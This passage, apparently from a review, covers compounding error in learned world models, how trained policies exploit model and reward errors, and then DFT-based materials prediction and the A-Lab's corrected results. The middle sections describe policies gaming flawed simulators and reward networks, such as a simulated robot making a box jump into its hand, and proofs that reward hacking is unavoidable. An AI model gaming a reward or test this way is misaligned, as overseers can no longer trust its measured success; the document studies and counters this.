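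The long rollouts depended on layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep their overall size fixed. If there are k numbers and the output weights have size W, the predicted state can change by at most √k·W per step. After H steps it can be at most H√k·W from its starting point, so the distance can grow only linearly with the number of steps, not exponentially.

Ni and colleagues trained models with and without layer normalisation on six datasets and tested each on three sets of recorded actions. Without it, the worst errors exploded in 16 of the 18 setups and the median error in 12. With it, neither exploded in any setup. But layer normalisation only limits how far a prediction can stray, so a prediction can still be wrong within that limit.

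These models predict fewer than 20 numbers per step, such as joint angles and speeds, so the result may not carry over to video. Dreamer 4's networks use a related normalisation, but its effect on drift is unknown. Ni and colleagues also tuned their method for each dataset using scores from the true simulator, which a team with only recordings couldn't do. Even with this tuning, the method averaged 80.1, slightly below the best rival's 83.6.

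### Imagined phone screens

Software agents that operate apps by tapping and typing also need practice data, but recordings of people are expensive and can expose private information. In *Imagine to Act*, Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026) generate the screens instead. A language model writes a task and describes each screen involved. Another program turns these descriptions into a list of what should appear and disappear at each step, and an image-editing model produces each new screenshot from the previous one.

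An AI judge scored the generated screens at 70.7 out of 100 after one step, 64.2 after five and 48.8 after ten. Scores for the same image editor without training on phone screens fell from 64.0 to 29.6. To keep degraded screens out of the training data, the researchers use a separate model to score each screenshot by how confidently the model could carry out the planned action from it. They discard any trajectory with a step that scores below 90.

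The filter checks whether a screen is usable, but not whether the real app would have shown it. The image editor can't reliably predict the right screen on its own either. When Ning and colleagues gave it only the action, without the list of changes, its accuracy fell from 68.1 to 21.6. Most of what happens after a tap therefore comes from a language model's prediction of how the app would respond. That prediction is less grounded than Dreamer 4's video model, which learned the effects of actions from the game itself.

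The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to imitate the generated examples and tested it on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in working phone apps. Its success rate rose from 30.2% to 39.4% without any recorded human trajectories. Training on real trajectories alone gave 42.7%, and combining all the data gave 48.3%. Most of the improvement over real data alone came from real screenshots with new colours and icons, which require no prediction. Real data plus these restyled screenshots reached 47.4%, so the imagined sequences added only 0.9 points.

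On the hardest tasks, the agent trained on the full mixture succeeded 10.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the agent trained only on real data. Ning and colleagues attribute the lower rate to a loss of fidelity over long sequences. That explanation fits their measurements, but each result comes from a single training run, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

### What remains unsolved for long video

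*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding error among the field's persistent challenges. More data may not solve it. In *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained a model on 18,000 Minecraft recordings and had it generate videos of about a minute, but at some point the picture would break down into noise or glare.

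They tracked the effective rank of the network's internal signals, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the signals vary. If pᵢ is the share of the signal's strength in direction i, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Four equally strong directions give 4, while one direction with 97% of the strength and three with 1% each give about 1.2. The effective rank dropped sharply as the picture broke down. It peaked after the model had trained on only about 10% of the data, then declined.

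Chen and colleagues suspect that the network learns to copy the previous frame, which works well when little changes but leaves less information in its internal signals. They added a term to the training objective that spreads the signals over more directions. One version raised a standard score for image quality from 44.4 to 72.1. This supports their explanation, but their model used only the latest 20 frames, about a tenth of Dreamer 4's context, and may fail for different reasons than Dreamer 4 does.

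The score also measures only how clean the frames look. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that a realistic video can still be an unreliable guide to action if the model loses track of things out of view. Dreamer 4 has this weakness because it can use only the last 9.6 seconds of video. If a player put iron in a chest and came back a minute later, the model would have no record of what was inside. Items in the player's inventory sometimes change even while on screen.

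Dreamer 4's training mostly avoids these problems by starting each rollout from real footage and practising one short task at a time. Practising a complete search for a diamond would require 24,000 consecutive frames, 125 times as many as fit in the model's context.

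## Policies that exploit errors in a learned world model

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They recorded 16.5 hours of the robot handling things with no fixed goal and fitted a video model to the recordings, using a design based on Dreamer 4's. Then they trained a policy inside the model by reinforcement learning, without starting from demonstrations or penalising unusual behaviour.

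The policy learned to score well in ways that could never work on a real table. In some imagined runs, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In others, the hand stayed well away and the box slid towards it. The reward came from another network, trained on human labels to recognise frames that show the task under way, and that network gave these impossible frames high scores.

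The researchers then ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, where the box doesn't jump to the hand, and recorded what happened. They retrained the video model on the old and new recordings together, trained a policy in the corrected model, and repeated this for seven rounds. Each round added between 0.19 and 1 hour of recordings, for a total of 4.4 hours. In the corrected model, the same hand movements no longer bring the box to the hand.

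The team shows the before-and-after comparison only in these imagined videos and gives no real success rate for a policy trained before the corrections. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials. A policy that imitated 231 human demonstrations did so in 7 of 10, but ten trials are too few to tell which policy is better. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in only 1 of 10 after training in the same corrected model. It also learned more slowly inside the model, so it may have failed for a reason other than exploiting the model's errors.

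### Drift and exploitation

Model exploitation requires an optimiser, which compares many ways of acting and keeps whichever scores best. If an error in the model raises the predicted reward for some behaviour, training tends to find that behaviour. Compounding error differs because it makes generated video drift away from reality even when the model follows a fixed list of actions, and nothing in that process selects for errors that raise the reward.

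Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the model's estimate of each one's return has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate for a policy picked at random is right on average, but the highest estimate is typically about 2.5 too high. With 10,000 policies to choose from, that error grows to about 3.9, even though the model is just as accurate.

The world model's predictions for a policy also become less accurate as the policy trains. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WoVR* that a policy's actions move away from the recorded ones as it learns, so the model has to predict results it has little data on. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) likewise notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states a changed policy visits.

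The usual test of a world model can therefore miss exploits. Researchers replay recorded actions in the model and compare the generated video with the real video. This measures drift, but the recordings may contain nothing like the actions an optimiser will try. Amigo and colleagues also had a person explore the G1's model through a virtual-reality headset to look for badly modelled situations. The policy searched much more widely, taking about 4 million imagined steps, or 111 hours at ten steps per second.

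### When imagined success rises and real success falls

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent exploits by changing the recordings that the world model learns from. Most robot recordings show people completing a task, so they contain few missed or dropped objects. Yin and colleagues instead let a robot arm play by itself for up to eight hours at a time. One AI model suggested tasks based on what was on the table, and another tried to carry them out, often clumsily.

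One study compared a video model trained on six hours of human demonstrations with one trained on six hours of robot play. On successful attempts, a standard measure of visual error was nearly the same for both, at 0.084 for the demonstration model and 0.082 for the play model. On missed grasps, it was 0.080 for the demonstration model and 0.066 for the play model. The difference was similar for slips and collisions.

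The team then used a model trained on robot play to fine-tune policies that had learned from five to ten demonstrations, and tested each version in 20 trials on the real arm. Real success rates rose by up to 65%. But with prolonged training, a policy could keep improving in the model while getting worse in reality. A small error in depth or contact timing is enough for the model to predict success where the real arm would narrowly miss. The decline was worst when a policy kept returning to a few imagined states with high rewards. Yin and colleagues recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training early, or keeping the policy close to the one it started from.

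Exploits did not always do harm. In several runs with weaker video models, policies learned nonsensical actions that succeeded only inside the model, yet these policies often worked well on the real arm. The researchers suspect that the nonsensical actions applied to situations that never arise in reality, while useful behavior from the rest of the training carried over. But elsewhere in the paper, training in a model built from human demonstrations lowered real success. Whether an exploit does harm may depend on the situation it starts from. The G1's exploit starts from an ordinary scene with a box on a table, so the real robot would attempt it too.

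### Why some reversal is unavoidable

A more accurate model has fewer errors to exploit, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that accuracy short of perfection almost never removes them all. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in reality, and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

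For the G1, π could be a policy that grasps the object clumsily but for real, and π′ could be one that adopts the lifting pose without grasping it. The definition concerns only how the model ranks the two policies, so a model that overrates every policy by the same amount is inaccurate but not exploitable in this sense.

The proof treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of each action in each situation. At any point, the gradient of J is the direction in which the real return rises fastest, and likewise for Ĵ and its return. If the two gradients point in different directions, some step raises one return and lowers the other.

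Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, x and y. In reality, the return rises by 1 for each unit of x and doesn't depend on y. In the model, it rises by 1 for each unit of either. Raising x by 0.01 and lowering y by 0.02 then increases the real return by 0.01 and decreases the imagined return by 0.01. The policies before and after this step are a reversed pair, meaning that the one with the higher real return has the lower imagined return. Such a step exists whenever the gradients of the real and imagined returns point in different directions, however small the angle between them.

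The model can avoid ranking any two policies in reverse order only if the gradients point in the same direction throughout some region. Each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, because it comes from solving a set of linear equations with one equation per situation. If the gradients of two such functions point in the same direction throughout one region, they do so everywhere, and the model ranks all policies in the correct order. Except in this case and the trivial one where every policy gets the same return, a reversed pair always exists.

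Restricting training to good policies doesn't help, since the proof works in any region where all the probabilities can vary a little, including the set of policies within a small margin of the best one. A short list of fixed policies is safer, because the model ranks them all correctly if its error on each is less than half the smallest difference between their real returns.

Reward hacking is defined the same way, but with two reward functions instead of two world models. The simulated arm that flipped its brick is an example. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that reward hacking is unavoidable on rich sets of policies, and the 2026 proof covers both reward hacking and the exploitation of world models.

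Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the real world and inventing a reward that ranks the worse policy higher. The reverse is not always possible. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on which of two buttons it presses, and each policy always presses one particular button. A badly chosen reward can rank the wrong button higher, but no error in the world model about what happens after a press can change the ranking.

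Skalse and colleagues also showed that for a finite list of policies, under mild conditions, there is always a genuinely different reward that causes no reversal. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the matching claim about world models, but in that counterexample every possible model ranks the three policies correctly, so there is nothing to exploit.

More recordings can correct a world model but not a badly chosen reward. With the G1, trained networks produced both the video and the reward, so a policy could exploit errors in either.

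### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore sets a tolerance, e, and counts a reversal only if reality prefers one policy by more than e and the model prefers the other by more than e. Let d be the model's largest one-step error in total variation, which is the most by which its probability for any set of next situations differs from the true probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal above the tolerance can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

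H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2.

The proof uses a sharper version of the simulation lemma. For an effective horizon of h steps, the model's estimate of any policy's return is off by at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)d).

In a reversal above the tolerance, the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2e, so at least one error exceeds e. Neither error can exceed e while B is at most e, so no such reversal can occur. Solving B = e for h gives H.

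With d = 0.01 and e = 1, H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. The largest possible return over that horizon is also 11, so the tolerance of 1 is about 9% of it. A robot that acts ten times per second, as the G1 does, could look 1.1 seconds ahead.

Over Dreamer 4's effective horizon of about 333 steps, the largest possible return is 333. Ruling out reversals above 33, a tenth of this return, requires d to be no more than about 0.00033, so the model can misplace only about one part in 3,000 of the probability in every situation and for every action. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(e/d) for a tolerance e. Doubling the horizon at the same tolerance therefore requires reducing the model's error to about a quarter.

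Dreamer 4 improved by practising in a video model, although nobody has shown that a video model is this accurate. This could happen because H is a worst-case guarantee, and beyond it large reversals are possible but not certain. The paper's worst case is a task with two actions, one safe and one that has probability d of ending all further reward, and a model that confuses the two, so it is wrong at every step in the most harmful way. More often, errors partly cancel or concern situations that the policy never enters. In two small exploitable examples with a largest possible return of 10, the biggest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem allowed 8.79 and 8.52.

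Total variation is also a strict measure for video. A model that always draws the box a millimetre from its true position gives the true outcome zero probability, so its d is 1, the maximum, even if a millimetre makes no difference to the task. The theorem also assumes a finite number of situations. It explains why long horizons are risky, but engineers can't easily use it to certify a video model.

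### Penalties for doubtful predictions

A common defence is to steer the policy away from situations where the model is probably wrong. Researchers can measure how much several models (an ensemble) disagree, as Ni and colleagues did to decide when to end a rollout. The policy then learns from a reduced reward,

r′ = r − λu,

where r is the predicted reward, u is the uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the policy should be. MOPO, a method from 2020, uses a penalty of this kind. MOReL, from the same year, sends the agent to a state it can't leave whenever uncertainty is too high.

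Such a penalty works only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. Amigo and colleagues tested this on 64 held-out recordings by generating eight predictions for each and measuring the ratio of the predictions' spread to their error, which should be near 1 for a well-calibrated model. The ratio was 0.665 for the large video model but 0.275 for a smaller one, whose predictions mostly agreed with one another while being wrong. A penalty based on the smaller model's spread would therefore miss much of the error. Policies trained only in that model failed on all three real-robot tasks.

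In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to estimate how unreliable a generated clip is. They made its training examples by replaying recorded actions in the video model and comparing the result with the real video in four ways, including depth and motion. The network gives each clip an unreliability score q between 0 and 1, and the policy receives (1 − αq) times the clip's reward, where α sets the strength of the penalty. A clip with q = 0.5 loses 15% of its reward when α is 0.3, and half when α is 1.

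On three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, this raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the best competing method. The best strength was α = 0.3 for two groups and α = 1 for the other, so it was hard to know in advance. On a real G1, successes rose from 27 to 32 in 40 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the score a proxy for physical validity, not a guarantee. Because the score comes from another trained network, a policy could in principle learn to exploit it too.

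Yin and colleagues considered using uncertainty in the opposite way, by sending the robot to record whatever the model predicted worst. They decided against this because the signal from a constantly retrained video model can be unstable, which also makes the robot harder to supervise.

### Staying close and stopping early

Dreamer 4's training penalises the policy for departing from human play. PlayWorld uses a stricter limit. Yin and colleagues froze the original policy, a diffusion model that turns random noise into an action, and trained only a small network that chooses the noise, so every action is one the original policy could have produced.

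The exploitability theorem implies that even a small region around a known policy contains reversals, but they should be small if the recordings cover that region well. Keeping the policy close to where it started limits what it can discover, though it can still learn new behavior. PlayWorld's fine-tuned policies recovered from mistakes by scooping up objects, which the demonstrations did not show. Amigo and colleagues did not limit how far the policy could move and needed seven rounds of corrections, but the two projects differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

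Researchers can stop training early without knowing where the model is wrong, but they need real trials to decide when to stop, and a few trials give a noisy estimate. If a policy truly succeeds 60% of the time, its measured success rate over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a fall to 50% could easily go unnoticed. If researchers test many versions and keep the one with the best result, that result will tend to overstate how good the policy is.

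### Alternating between model and reality

Early stopping uses real trials only to decide when training should end. Researchers can also use those trials to correct the model, as Amigo and colleagues did. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a training method around such corrections. They trained a policy in a video model, ran it on a real robot arm, added the recordings to the model's training data and retrained the model. Then they trained the policy again from its original starting point.

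The arm had to put a cup on a plate or push a cube into a dustpan. The table shows the number of successes in 30 real trials.

| Task | Imitation only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on plate | 4 (13.3%) | 11 (36.7%) | 15 (50.0%) |
| Cube into dustpan | 8 (26.7%) | 12 (40.0%) | 16 (53.3%) |

Across both tasks, successes rose from 12 to 31 in 60 trials, which is very unlikely to be chance. Only eight of the extra successes came from the second round, so the evidence that repeating the loop helps is weaker.

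After the first round, the cube policy had learned to exploit the model by moving in front of the cube, a movement that the model predicted poorly. The policy's real success rate still rose, which fits Yin and colleagues' observation that a policy can learn an exploit without losing everything else it has learned. After the new recordings corrected the model, the next policy was more precise.

Liu and colleagues also deliberately included recordings of near misses, in which the arm almost completed the task. Leaving these out reduced the share of real-robot test cases in which the generated video's outcome matched the real one from 90% to 54%. The loop is slow. Training a policy takes 25 to 35 hours, and retraining the video model takes about four hours on eight high-end processors. The generated video degrades badly after about 300 frames, so Liu and colleagues left out longer tasks.

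Jiang and colleagues also retrained their model on the changed policy's behaviour, but only once. They used the LIBERO simulator in place of the real world and gave each method 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks. Their own method used 1,500 attempts by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one. They also started some imagined runs near the moments where the current policy tended to fail, so the model had fewer steps in which to make errors.

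Jiang and colleagues' method, which retrains its video model, raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator, with the same number of attempts, reached 44.6%, and an earlier method that trained its video model only once reached 50.9%. Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model, so retraining explains only part of the gain. When Chen, Liu and colleagues reran the method without retraining, it averaged 60.9% on three groups of tasks, compared with the 80.8% Jiang and colleagues had reported. This suggests that retraining matters, but the two teams' training set-ups also differed.

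Each round corrects only the errors that the latest policy exploited. After KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, attackers won with slightly different rings. An eighth round on the G1 might likewise expose errors that the first seven missed. The method also requires trying an exploit in reality and recording the failure. That was easy with a humanoid reaching for a box, but a team can't test a driving policy on a public road if it relies on other cars vanishing before a collision.

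## Predicted materials and the A-Lab, where computed stability met synthesis

Researchers looking for new materials also search in a model first and then test the best candidates in the laboratory. The model uses quantum mechanics to calculate whether a crystal would be stable. To test a prediction, researchers mix the ingredients, heat them and identify what formed. Programs have screened millions of crystals, but laboratories usually test a few dozen predictions at a time.

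### What density functional theory computes

The energy of a crystal depends mainly on how its electrons arrange themselves around the atomic nuclei. An exact calculation has to track every electron together with all the others, which is impractical for all but the smallest systems. Density functional theory (DFT) works instead with the electron density n, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. The program takes the positions of the nuclei and looks for the density with the lowest energy,

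E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + U[n] + X[n],

plus a fixed amount for the repulsion between nuclei. T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they didn't interact, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the repulsion within the averaged electron cloud. X corrects for everything else, such as the way electrons avoid one another. An exact X exists, but nobody knows a usable formula for it, so programs use approximations called functionals.

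A crystal with a low energy can still be unstable if its atoms could reach a lower one by forming other compounds. The energy above the hull is the difference, per atom, between the crystal's energy and that of the lowest-energy combination of phases with the same overall composition. The hull is the lower edge of a graph of energy against composition. A crystal on the hull is stable at absolute zero, and one above it could lower its energy by turning into other phases.

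In a simple example, the elements A and B have energy 0 by convention, and the compound AB has −0.500 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A candidate, A₃B, could break up into one unit of AB and two atoms of A. This mixture has a total energy of −1.000 eV across four atoms, or −0.250 eV per atom. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −0.270 eV per atom, it looks stable by 0.020 eV. If the true value is −0.240 eV, A₃B is actually unstable by 0.010 eV, and an error of 0.030 eV has made it look stable. An error in the energy of AB can have the same effect. If the true energy of AB is −0.550 eV per atom, the mixture has −0.275 eV per atom, and A₃B is unstable even if its DFT energy is correct.

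Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, report a case of this second kind. Every attempt to make the predicted compound La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT places 0.120 eV per atom above the hull. Correcting the calculated energy of LaMnO₃ would change the prediction for La₅Mn₅O₁₆ to unstable.

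Databases can also disagree because they use different settings and compare each crystal with different competitors. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) looked up the same compounds in three databases and then tried to make them. The table gives four examples, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The set of competitors excludes the compound itself, so a negative number is the margin by which a database predicts the compound to be stable.

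| Compound | OQMD | Materials Project | Alexandria | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZrPt₅Si | −41.8 | −41.8 | −21.5 | The predicted structure |
| Hf₂MoIr | −12.0 | −9.1 | +3.7 | A disordered version |
| YCoSi | −42.9 | +16.9 | −31.1 | A different, known structure |
| Ti₂Pt₈Ge | −3.9 | −45.4 | +103.0 | A platinum-rich phase and unidentified material |

### GNoME and the errors it inherited

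In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME project used neural networks to search far beyond the known compounds. These networks represent a crystal as a graph, with atoms as points and lines between neighbours, and predict the crystal's energy. The researchers trained them on DFT results, ran DFT on the most promising candidates, and added the new results to the training data.

The network is trained to match DFT, so if DFT underestimates the energy of a family of crystals by 0.030 eV, a network that matches it perfectly will make the same error. Running DFT on the favoured candidates removes the network's mistakes but not those of DFT. In this respect DFT resembles the biased verifier that Yi and colleagues studied, which pulled a model towards the verifier's estimate.

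GNoME predicted more than 2 million new crystal structures, according to NetEase's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026). About 380,000 of them remained on the hull, meaning they were predicted to be stable, when the new crystals were also compared with one another. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were all three of new, credible and useful. Stability is only a first requirement, since a stable compound may not conduct electricity, store charge or do anything else people need.

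A large search also accumulates false positives, much as a policy finds the flaws in a world model. Suppose a search covers 50 crystals that are stable by 0.040 eV per atom and 1,000 that are unstable by the same amount. If the calculation has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.030 eV per atom, about 45 of the stable crystals and 91 of the unstable ones will look stable. Two thirds of the crystals predicted to be stable are actually unstable, although the calculation classifies 91% of all the crystals correctly.

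Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's main researchers, described a related worry to Latitude Media. He said machine learning works best on cases like its training data, but people in science and technology care almost entirely about cases outside it.

### What an ideal crystal leaves out

These databases describe perfect crystals at absolute zero, in which every atom has a fixed place. In a real sample, two elements may share a set of sites at random. This disorder lowers the free energy, which determines stability at a given temperature. If the two elements share the sites equally, the free energy falls by kT ln 2 per shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, this is about 0.076 eV.

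In Hf₂MoIr, molybdenum and iridium can mix randomly across half of all the atomic sites, which lowers the free energy by up to 0.038 eV per atom at 1,000 °C. The ordered arrangement is favored at that temperature only if its energy is lower by more than this. When Di Gianluca and colleagues held a sample at 1,000 °C for a week, the hafnium atoms partly ordered, but the molybdenum and iridium atoms stayed mixed.

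The calculation also doesn't cover the reactions that lead to the compound. Ingredients often form something else first, and the reaction may stall there if the next step releases little energy.

### How the A-Lab chose, cooked and measured

Gerbrand Ceder's team in Berkeley, California, built the A-Lab to make predicted compounds with robots and learn from failed attempts. Szymanski and colleagues took their targets from the Materials Project and cross-checked them against DeepMind's database. They looked for compounds that were on the hull or less than 0.010 eV per atom above it, and that were missing from the main database of experimental crystal structures. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as compositions listed in a reference handbook or in a dataset that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were predicted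 to be stable in air. The team chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of ingredients. This imitates a chemist who starts from the recipe for a related compound. A second model proposed the temperature.

Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes, dried the mixture and loaded it into one of four furnaces, which held up to eight samples each. After four hours at full temperature, the samples cooled, and the robots ground them and put them in an X-ray diffractometer for eight minutes.

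A diffractometer measures how strongly a sample reflects X-rays at each angle. Layers of atoms a distance d apart produce a peak at the angle θ that satisfies λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the X-ray wavelength. Each crystal therefore has its own pattern of peaks, but the patterns overlap in a mixture.

The A-Lab analyzed these patterns automatically. A neural network was trained on 200 simulated patterns for each compound that might be present, with variations for strain, impurities and poor crystallinity. One hundred copies of the network, each with a random part switched off, then voted on what the sample contained. Another program, trained by reinforcement learning, carried out a fitting procedure called Rietveld refinement. It adjusted quantities such as the spacing of the atoms and the share of each compound until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible.

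If the target made up no more than half of the product, the A-Lab planned another recipe. Its planning method was based on the assumption that solids mostly react two at a time, and it recorded which pairs had reacted and what they had formed. It then searched for ingredients that avoided intermediate compounds with little energy left to drive the final reaction. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first route passed through two compounds whose reaction to form the target would release only 0.008 eV per atom. A new route passed through a different compound and increased the energy released in the last step to 0.077 eV per atom, which raised the yield by about 70%. The recorded reactions also let the A-Lab skip recipes whose outcome it could infer, which cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%.

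The team originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

### The critique and the correction

In 2024, Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. As Di Gianluca and colleagues summarise the critique, about two thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds, and earlier papers had described most of the rest.

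Atomic order is easy to misjudge because it often shows up only in weak X-ray diffraction peaks. If molybdenum and iridium alternate regularly in Hf₂MoIr, the diffraction pattern should have an extra peak at 23.6 degrees. That peak disappears if the two elements mix at random, because X-rays then scatter as if from an average of the two, while most of the strong peaks stay about where they were. A program that tries only the ordered structure can therefore fit a disordered sample well.

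Refinement programs usually measure the fit by

R = √[Σ w(y − ŷ)² / Σ wy²],

where y is the measured intensity at each angle, ŷ the calculated one and w a weight. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable pXRD*, point out that a low R shows that a structure is consistent with the measurement, but not that no other structure fits equally well or better.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) replied in *Author Correction*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. They said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 reported successes. After refining the X-ray patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 of these and judged the other four inconclusive from X-rays alone. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, and reviewers examined the new analysis.

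In the corrected paper, the team no longer claims novelty and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. The disagreement about disorder remains because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. That standard is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a requested composition, but poor for judging whether DFT predicted a new material.

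The dispute was about what the diffractometer's readings meant, since nobody disputed the readings themselves. In the A-Lab, a program interpreted each diffraction pattern, and its interpretation determined what happened next. Once the program reported that a target made up more than half of a sample, the lab stopped work on that target. A false success would therefore have ended the search, with no later experiment to expose the error, and added a wrong entry to the record of reactions that guided other recipes.

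Even with the corrected count, the experiments taught the team things that DFT could not. Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target, so the choice of ingredients mattered a great deal. Learning from failures improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had no yield at first. Of the 17 failed targets, 11 involved slow reactions, and people later made two of these by regrinding the powders and heating them further. The team attributes three other failures to errors in the calculations. It also found no clear relation between a target's predicted stability and whether the A-Lab could make it, although all the targets were on or near the hull.

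### Thirty-four predictions with a stricter standard

Di Gianluca and colleagues tested how often database predictions hold up, counting only a new, ordered compound with the predicted structure as a success. They chose 34 compounds and made each by arc melting, which uses an electric arc to fuse the ingredients. They compared ordered and disordered models for the samples instead of accepting the first good fit.

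Six targets formed a structure that at least one database had predicted to be stable. Two of these turned out to be known already, and a third had a structure type known from a closely related compound. The other three, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new. For GdPt₂Ge, the database the team had picked it from predicted the wrong structure, but another database had the right one. Ten targets formed disordered versions of a predicted structure. Most of the rest separated into several phases.

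A failure by arc melting doesn't prove that a compound can't exist, since another method might produce it. For ten of the targets, chemists knew of no compound containing the same three elements, and none of the ten formed as predicted. An earlier team led by Gautier made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a family whose chemistry researchers understood well. The predictions were least reliable where people had the least experience, but several of the ten also had small predicted stability margins or none, so unfamiliar chemistry may not be the only reason.

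Some of the failures were predictable. The team used a separate model to estimate, from a compound's formula, how likely its elements are to share sites. All six targets that formed a predicted structure had estimates of 20% or less. Many others with low estimates failed for different reasons, so filtering by this estimate can prevent wasted experiments but can't confirm a prediction.

### Better calculations and faster laboratories

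Newer functionals such as r²SCAN use more information about the electrons and generally predict formation energies better than the older standard, PBE, but take longer to compute. New datasets also fill gaps in the physics, such as magnetism, which earlier datasets often left out to save computing time even though it strongly affects iron, cobalt and nickel. SandboxAQ (2026) released 13.5 million DFT calculations on catalysts with magnetism included. The calculations took about 400,000 processor-hours.

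Neural networks trained on such data let researchers use the results with much less computation. In autumn 2026, Meta released UMA Nitro, a faster version of its general model of atoms. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) reports that UMA models identified many crystal forms of drug molecules without extra training. Using better functionals and adding missing physics can raise the limit on fidelity, whereas a faster network or more calculations of the same kind only help researchers get closer to that limit.

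Laboratories have become faster too. The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026) in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who can try to fix the problem remotely. Radical AI, a New York company where Ceder is chief science officer, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. Rock-Torcivia (2026) describes its closed loop in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*.

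Interpreting the results is less of a problem when the goal is a property that an instrument measures fairly directly. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a system called Rainbow, which carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals and optimised how efficiently they emit light and how pure their colour is. A mistake about a crystal's structure would matter less in this case, because Rainbow could still measure which sample was brighter.

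### Periodic Labs and experiments as a training signal

Other developers have connected language models to robotic laboratories for biology and organic chemistry. Periodic Labs, founded in 2025, wants to train language models on experiments with inorganic materials, beginning with superconductors and magnets. Its founders are Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, and Liam Fedus, a former head of post-training at OpenAI. The company started with $300 million from investors.

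Fedus explains the reasoning in an October 2026 interview covered by 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Published data on materials is noisy, two groups can get different results from the same experiment, and papers leave out important details. Papers also rarely report failures, so a model trained on them learns from a biased sample. Simulations can suggest which arrangements of atoms are stable, but Fedus considers real experiments essential for choosing among the hypotheses. The A-Lab's history supports his complaint about the literature. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* reports 41 new compounds from the A-Lab, a figure the lab's team has since withdrawn.

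In *Investing in Periodic Labs*, a16z, one of the company's investors, goes further and argues that the uncertainty that matters can't be resolved without an experiment. That may be true, but an experiment doesn't always resolve it, as the four inconclusive A-Lab compounds show.

Periodic's scientists met this difficulty early, when even a small laboratory produced more data than they could interpret. The company therefore built its first model, Periodic Neon, to read X-ray patterns. It started with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight language model with a trillion parameters, and trained it further on papers, code and laboratory data. The company then applied reinforcement learning using its own experiments.

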